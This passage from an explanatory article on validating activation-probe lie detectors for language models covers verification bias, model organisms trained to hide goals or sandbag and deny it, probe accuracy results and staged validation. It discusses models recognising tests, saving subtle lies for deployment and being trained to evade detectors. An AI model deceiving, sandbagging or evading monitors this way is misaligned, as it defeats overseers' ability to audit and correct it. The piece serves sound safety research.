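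A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In their test on politically sensitive questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues used an American model to judge Chinese ones, because a judge with the same censorship would have marked the false answers as true.

### The harm that nobody checks for

A developer who investigates only flagged sessions learns how many flags are wrong, but not how many harmful sessions the probe misses. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Suppose a probe flags 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and reviewers read only those 1,000 and find that 300 are harmful. Every harmful session the developer knows about was flagged, so the probe's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

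Suppose the reviewers also check 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find that four are harmful. That rate, 0.2%, implies about 198 harmful sessions among all 99,000 unflagged ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all checked) | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged (estimated from 2,000) | 198 | 98,802 | 99,000 |
| Total | 498 | 99,502 | 100,000 |

The estimated sensitivity is 300 of 498, or 60%, but this is very uncertain because it depends on only four discoveries. Wilson's formula gives a range of about 77 to 508 missed sessions, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 80%. Even if the reviewers had found nothing in the sample, the probe could have missed about 150 harmful sessions, which would put its sensitivity at 67%.

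A developer can get a better estimate from the same amount of work by checking more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, where most of the misses probably are. If reviewers check one in ten of these and one in 100 of the rest, each harmful session they find counts as ten in the first group and 100 in the second. Reviewers should get flagged and unflagged sessions in one mixed queue, without the scores.

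The MacArthur researchers avoided verification bias by interviewing every patient they could reach, regardless of what anyone had predicted. Tests of lie detectors often have this bias. Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues both kept a lie about hidden goals only if the model's written reasoning revealed it.

### Experiments that only models allow

AI researchers can test a flag on a model they have trained to have a particular flaw, whereas psychiatrists can't create a dangerous patient to test a checklist. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study. Its creators know what flaw it has without waiting for an incident or relying on a court's verdict. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the version of Qwen that promotes Bird Labs, they also gave it a password that makes it reveal its goal. With an enterprise customer,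 the password worked in 99 of 100 attempts.

Researchers can also run the same situation many times. Hollinsworth and colleagues used exam questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten of its neutral runs. They then added a note that the answer key gave a particular letter, and ran each version up to 16 times. On one question about prehistory, a model had always chosen C. When told that the key gave D, it argued for D without mentioning the key. The researchers asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and filled in "Yes." as the model's reply. This gave them an honest and a deceptive case for the same question. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe separated the two almost perfectly, but so did the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no". The answer key may also have changed the model's mind, in which case its argument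 for D was sincere.

A third advantage is that researchers can remove one possible cause and leave everything else the same. A hospital can't do this to find out whether a patient's drinking caused his violence. The Bird Labs model's behaviour disappears when one line of its instructions changes, and so does most of the probe's signal. If the probe had reacted to the words of the question or to a general effect of the training, its scores should have stayed high.

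### Checking that a model organism is really lying

A planted behaviour is useful for testing a lie detector only if the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues at AISI surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence of such a belief in most of them. One family's creators wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

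The model that researchers start from can also make test results misleading. Many organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and 17.5% to 20% of its answers were confessions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. A tester who questions only the trained version of Llama might mistake such confessions for evidence of a planted goal.

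The researchers then made 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote instructions that described it and told the model to deny it. They gave the model these instructions along with about 2,000 questions, had another model lightly edit the transcripts, and then trained Qwen on them with the instructions removed. They kept only runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

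Such reasoning might be a memorised phrase, so they also tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief would matter. One organism was supposed to believe that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it used the feminine form, *contente*, although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. These rates should not be expected to reach 100%, because a model could often answer the gender tasks well without using the belief. The organisms that underperformed in mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

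### Why the probes failed

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first was the Apollo probe. For the second, their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, they asked the model whether it lied and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. For the third, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and looked for a pattern in its probabilities of answering yes, without using activations. The table compares the detectors' results on models told to lie with those on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance.

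| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Apollo probe's failure came from its threshold. The probe ranked the organisms' answers as well as the Did-You-Lie probe did, with an AUC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. If the scores followed two equally wide bell curves, the best threshold at that AUC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The researchers had set the threshold using harmless instructions from another dataset, and it evidently didn't suit these conversations.

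To find out whether the training was also responsible, they gave an untrained Qwen the original instructions about the user's gender and asked it the same questions. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method still did no better than chance, at 0.50 and 0.51, so neither could detect this kind of lie even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the untrained model, so the training probably caused its poor result on the trained organisms.

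An AI judge that read the model's reasoning did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected the organisms' lies because the reasoning revealed them, so the comparison favoured the judge.

### Why later probes did better

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on the seven organisms based on the newer Qwen model. The table gives average AUCs for each group of organisms. The figures for the Did-You-Lie probe cover both Qwen models. The group averages are approximate because Hollinsworth and colleagues read them off a chart.

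| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe, reasoning kept | Axial probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours from *AuditBench* | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Belief about the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Underperforming in mathematics | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Median organism | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The axial probe has a more complex design that combines six layers and many tokens. To measure how much the design helped, the researchers trained simple linear probes on the same data, each using a single layer. At the four deeper layers, these had median AUCs between 0.74 and 0.86. The design therefore explains about half of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.94 when compared with the best of these probes, and all of it when compared with the worst. The rest could come from the larger and more varied training data, the different questions or other changes, whose effects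 the researchers didn't separate.

The headline figure of 0.94 also comes from activations recorded while the model's reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, was still in the conversation. When Cooney and colleagues removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the axial probe kept its lead on the *AuditBench* behaviours but had no lead on the gender organisms. This comparison is also not perfectly fair, because they let the model reason again before it said whether it had lied.

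Ranking lies above honest answers is also easier than catching lies with few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across these seven organisms and the Bird Labs model, and only 5% of the lies about mathematics. The later probes extracted much more information from the activations than the earlier ones did, but an auditor who relied on them would still miss most of the lies from a typical organism.

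### Learning from a handful of real cases

Researchers can make unlimited planted examples, but a developer may have only three or four confirmed cases of a model misbehaving by itself. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how to train a probe with so few examples. They used spam emails and dishonest answers from the MASK test as stand-ins for misbehaviour, and trained probes on one to ten of these plus either an equal number of harmless examples or many more.

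Using many harmless examples helped. With 1,750 ordinary emails, the average AUC for spam was 0.045 higher than with equal numbers, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 percentage points. For dishonesty, with 340 honest answers, the gains were 0.055 and 3 points. The AUC gain almost vanished with 50 or more real examples. On text messages, the email probes' AUC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam they caught fell by 3 points.

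They also had another model write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the writing style of the model that wrote the extra spam.

The word "reliable" in the title is too strong. The averages cover only the five types of probe that performed best, and spam is a much simpler concept than a hidden plan. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the finished probes on hundreds of labelled examples, which a developer with four real cases would not have. They set aside none of their few positive examples for choosing the probe's settings, because a developer could hardly spare them in practice.

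A developer with so few cases doesn't have enough for both training and a convincing test. If a probe catches all of three independent cases that it has never seen, its sensitivity could still be as low as 37% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). If it catches all of ten, the limit is 74%. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 90% of such cases, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. It therefore makes sense to train mostly on planted examples and save the real cases for testing.

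### Planted flaws and recognised tests

This plan works only if planted flaws resemble natural ones. Cooney and colleagues point out that their organisms learned from transcripts of a model following instructions, so the organisms' lies may resemble obedience to a hidden prompt. A model that learned to lie on its own, at another stage of training, might represent lying differently. Researchers also have to prove that an organism is lying, so the test cases include only lies they have some way to detect.

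A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Opus 4.6 apparently did on part of a coding benchmark. A man being assessed for violence risk can claim to have stopped drinking to impress the assessor, though he can't change his past convictions. Cooney and colleagues describe how a model could make its lies easy to detect in a test and save the subtle ones for later, which would be worse than behaving well during tests. They know of no study that has looked for this in lie detection.

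Both problems change the mix of lies the probe has to detect. Suppose a probe catches 90% of crude lies and 50% of subtle ones. If 80% of the lies in the test are crude, its measured sensitivity is 82%. If only 20% are crude in actual use, the same probe will catch 58%. Adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this drop.

Cooney and colleagues propose, but haven't yet run, a contest in which one team trains models to lie without setting off the detector and another team tries to catch them. Evasion is easy to measure, so the first team can train for it directly. Its training would need to push models towards evasion at least as strongly as a developer's ordinary training might, but the team usually has much less computing power than the developer.

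### What each test would allow a developer to claim

The table lists these tests in order. "Established" means the step is normal practice in the field named. "Extrapolated" means the step comes from medicine or violence research, and no recognised standard yet requires it for probes.

| Step | Evidence | Strongest claim it permits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal test | Unused examples from the original sources, with near-copies kept on the same side of the split | The probe separates examples like these | Established in clinical prediction and machine learning |
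| 2. External test | New sources, a threshold fixed in advance and, if possible, outside testers | The probe also works on these other sources, with the stated error rates | Established in clinical prediction, less consistent in AI |
| 3. Planted flaws | Organisms with separate evidence of what they believe, compared with the original model and with versions that differ in one respect | The probe detects this planted flaw, and not just the topic or a side effect of training | Used in some AI research |
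| 4. Evasion test | Models trained to escape the probe | The probe withstands this much pressure to evade it | Proposed by Cooney and colleagues |
| 5. Silent trial | Live sessions in which the score triggers no automatic response, with blind review of flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest | For this model version and these users, a stated share of flags is right and the probe catches an estimated share of the harm | Established in medicine, extrapolated to probes |
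| 6. Controlled trial | Similar groups of sessions with and without the flag in use, assigned at random | Using the flag reduces harm | Established in medicine, extrapolated to probes |

A probe that fails at one step can still support the claims from the steps before it. During a silent trial, reviewers who find serious harm in progress should stop it and record that they did. After a model update, the developer must repeat at least the steps its current claims depend on.

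None of these steps would let a developer say that a model almost certainly has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues call the ability to make such claims the "strong hope" for lie detectors and consider it well out of reach. A developer would need to know how often the probe misses a capable model that is hiding a goal, and no one has a collection of such models to test it on. Cooney and colleagues find a weaker hope more plausible, in which a lie detector is one of several auditing tools and is useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. For that purpose, a developer only needs to show that auditors who have the probe find more hidden problems than auditors who don't.
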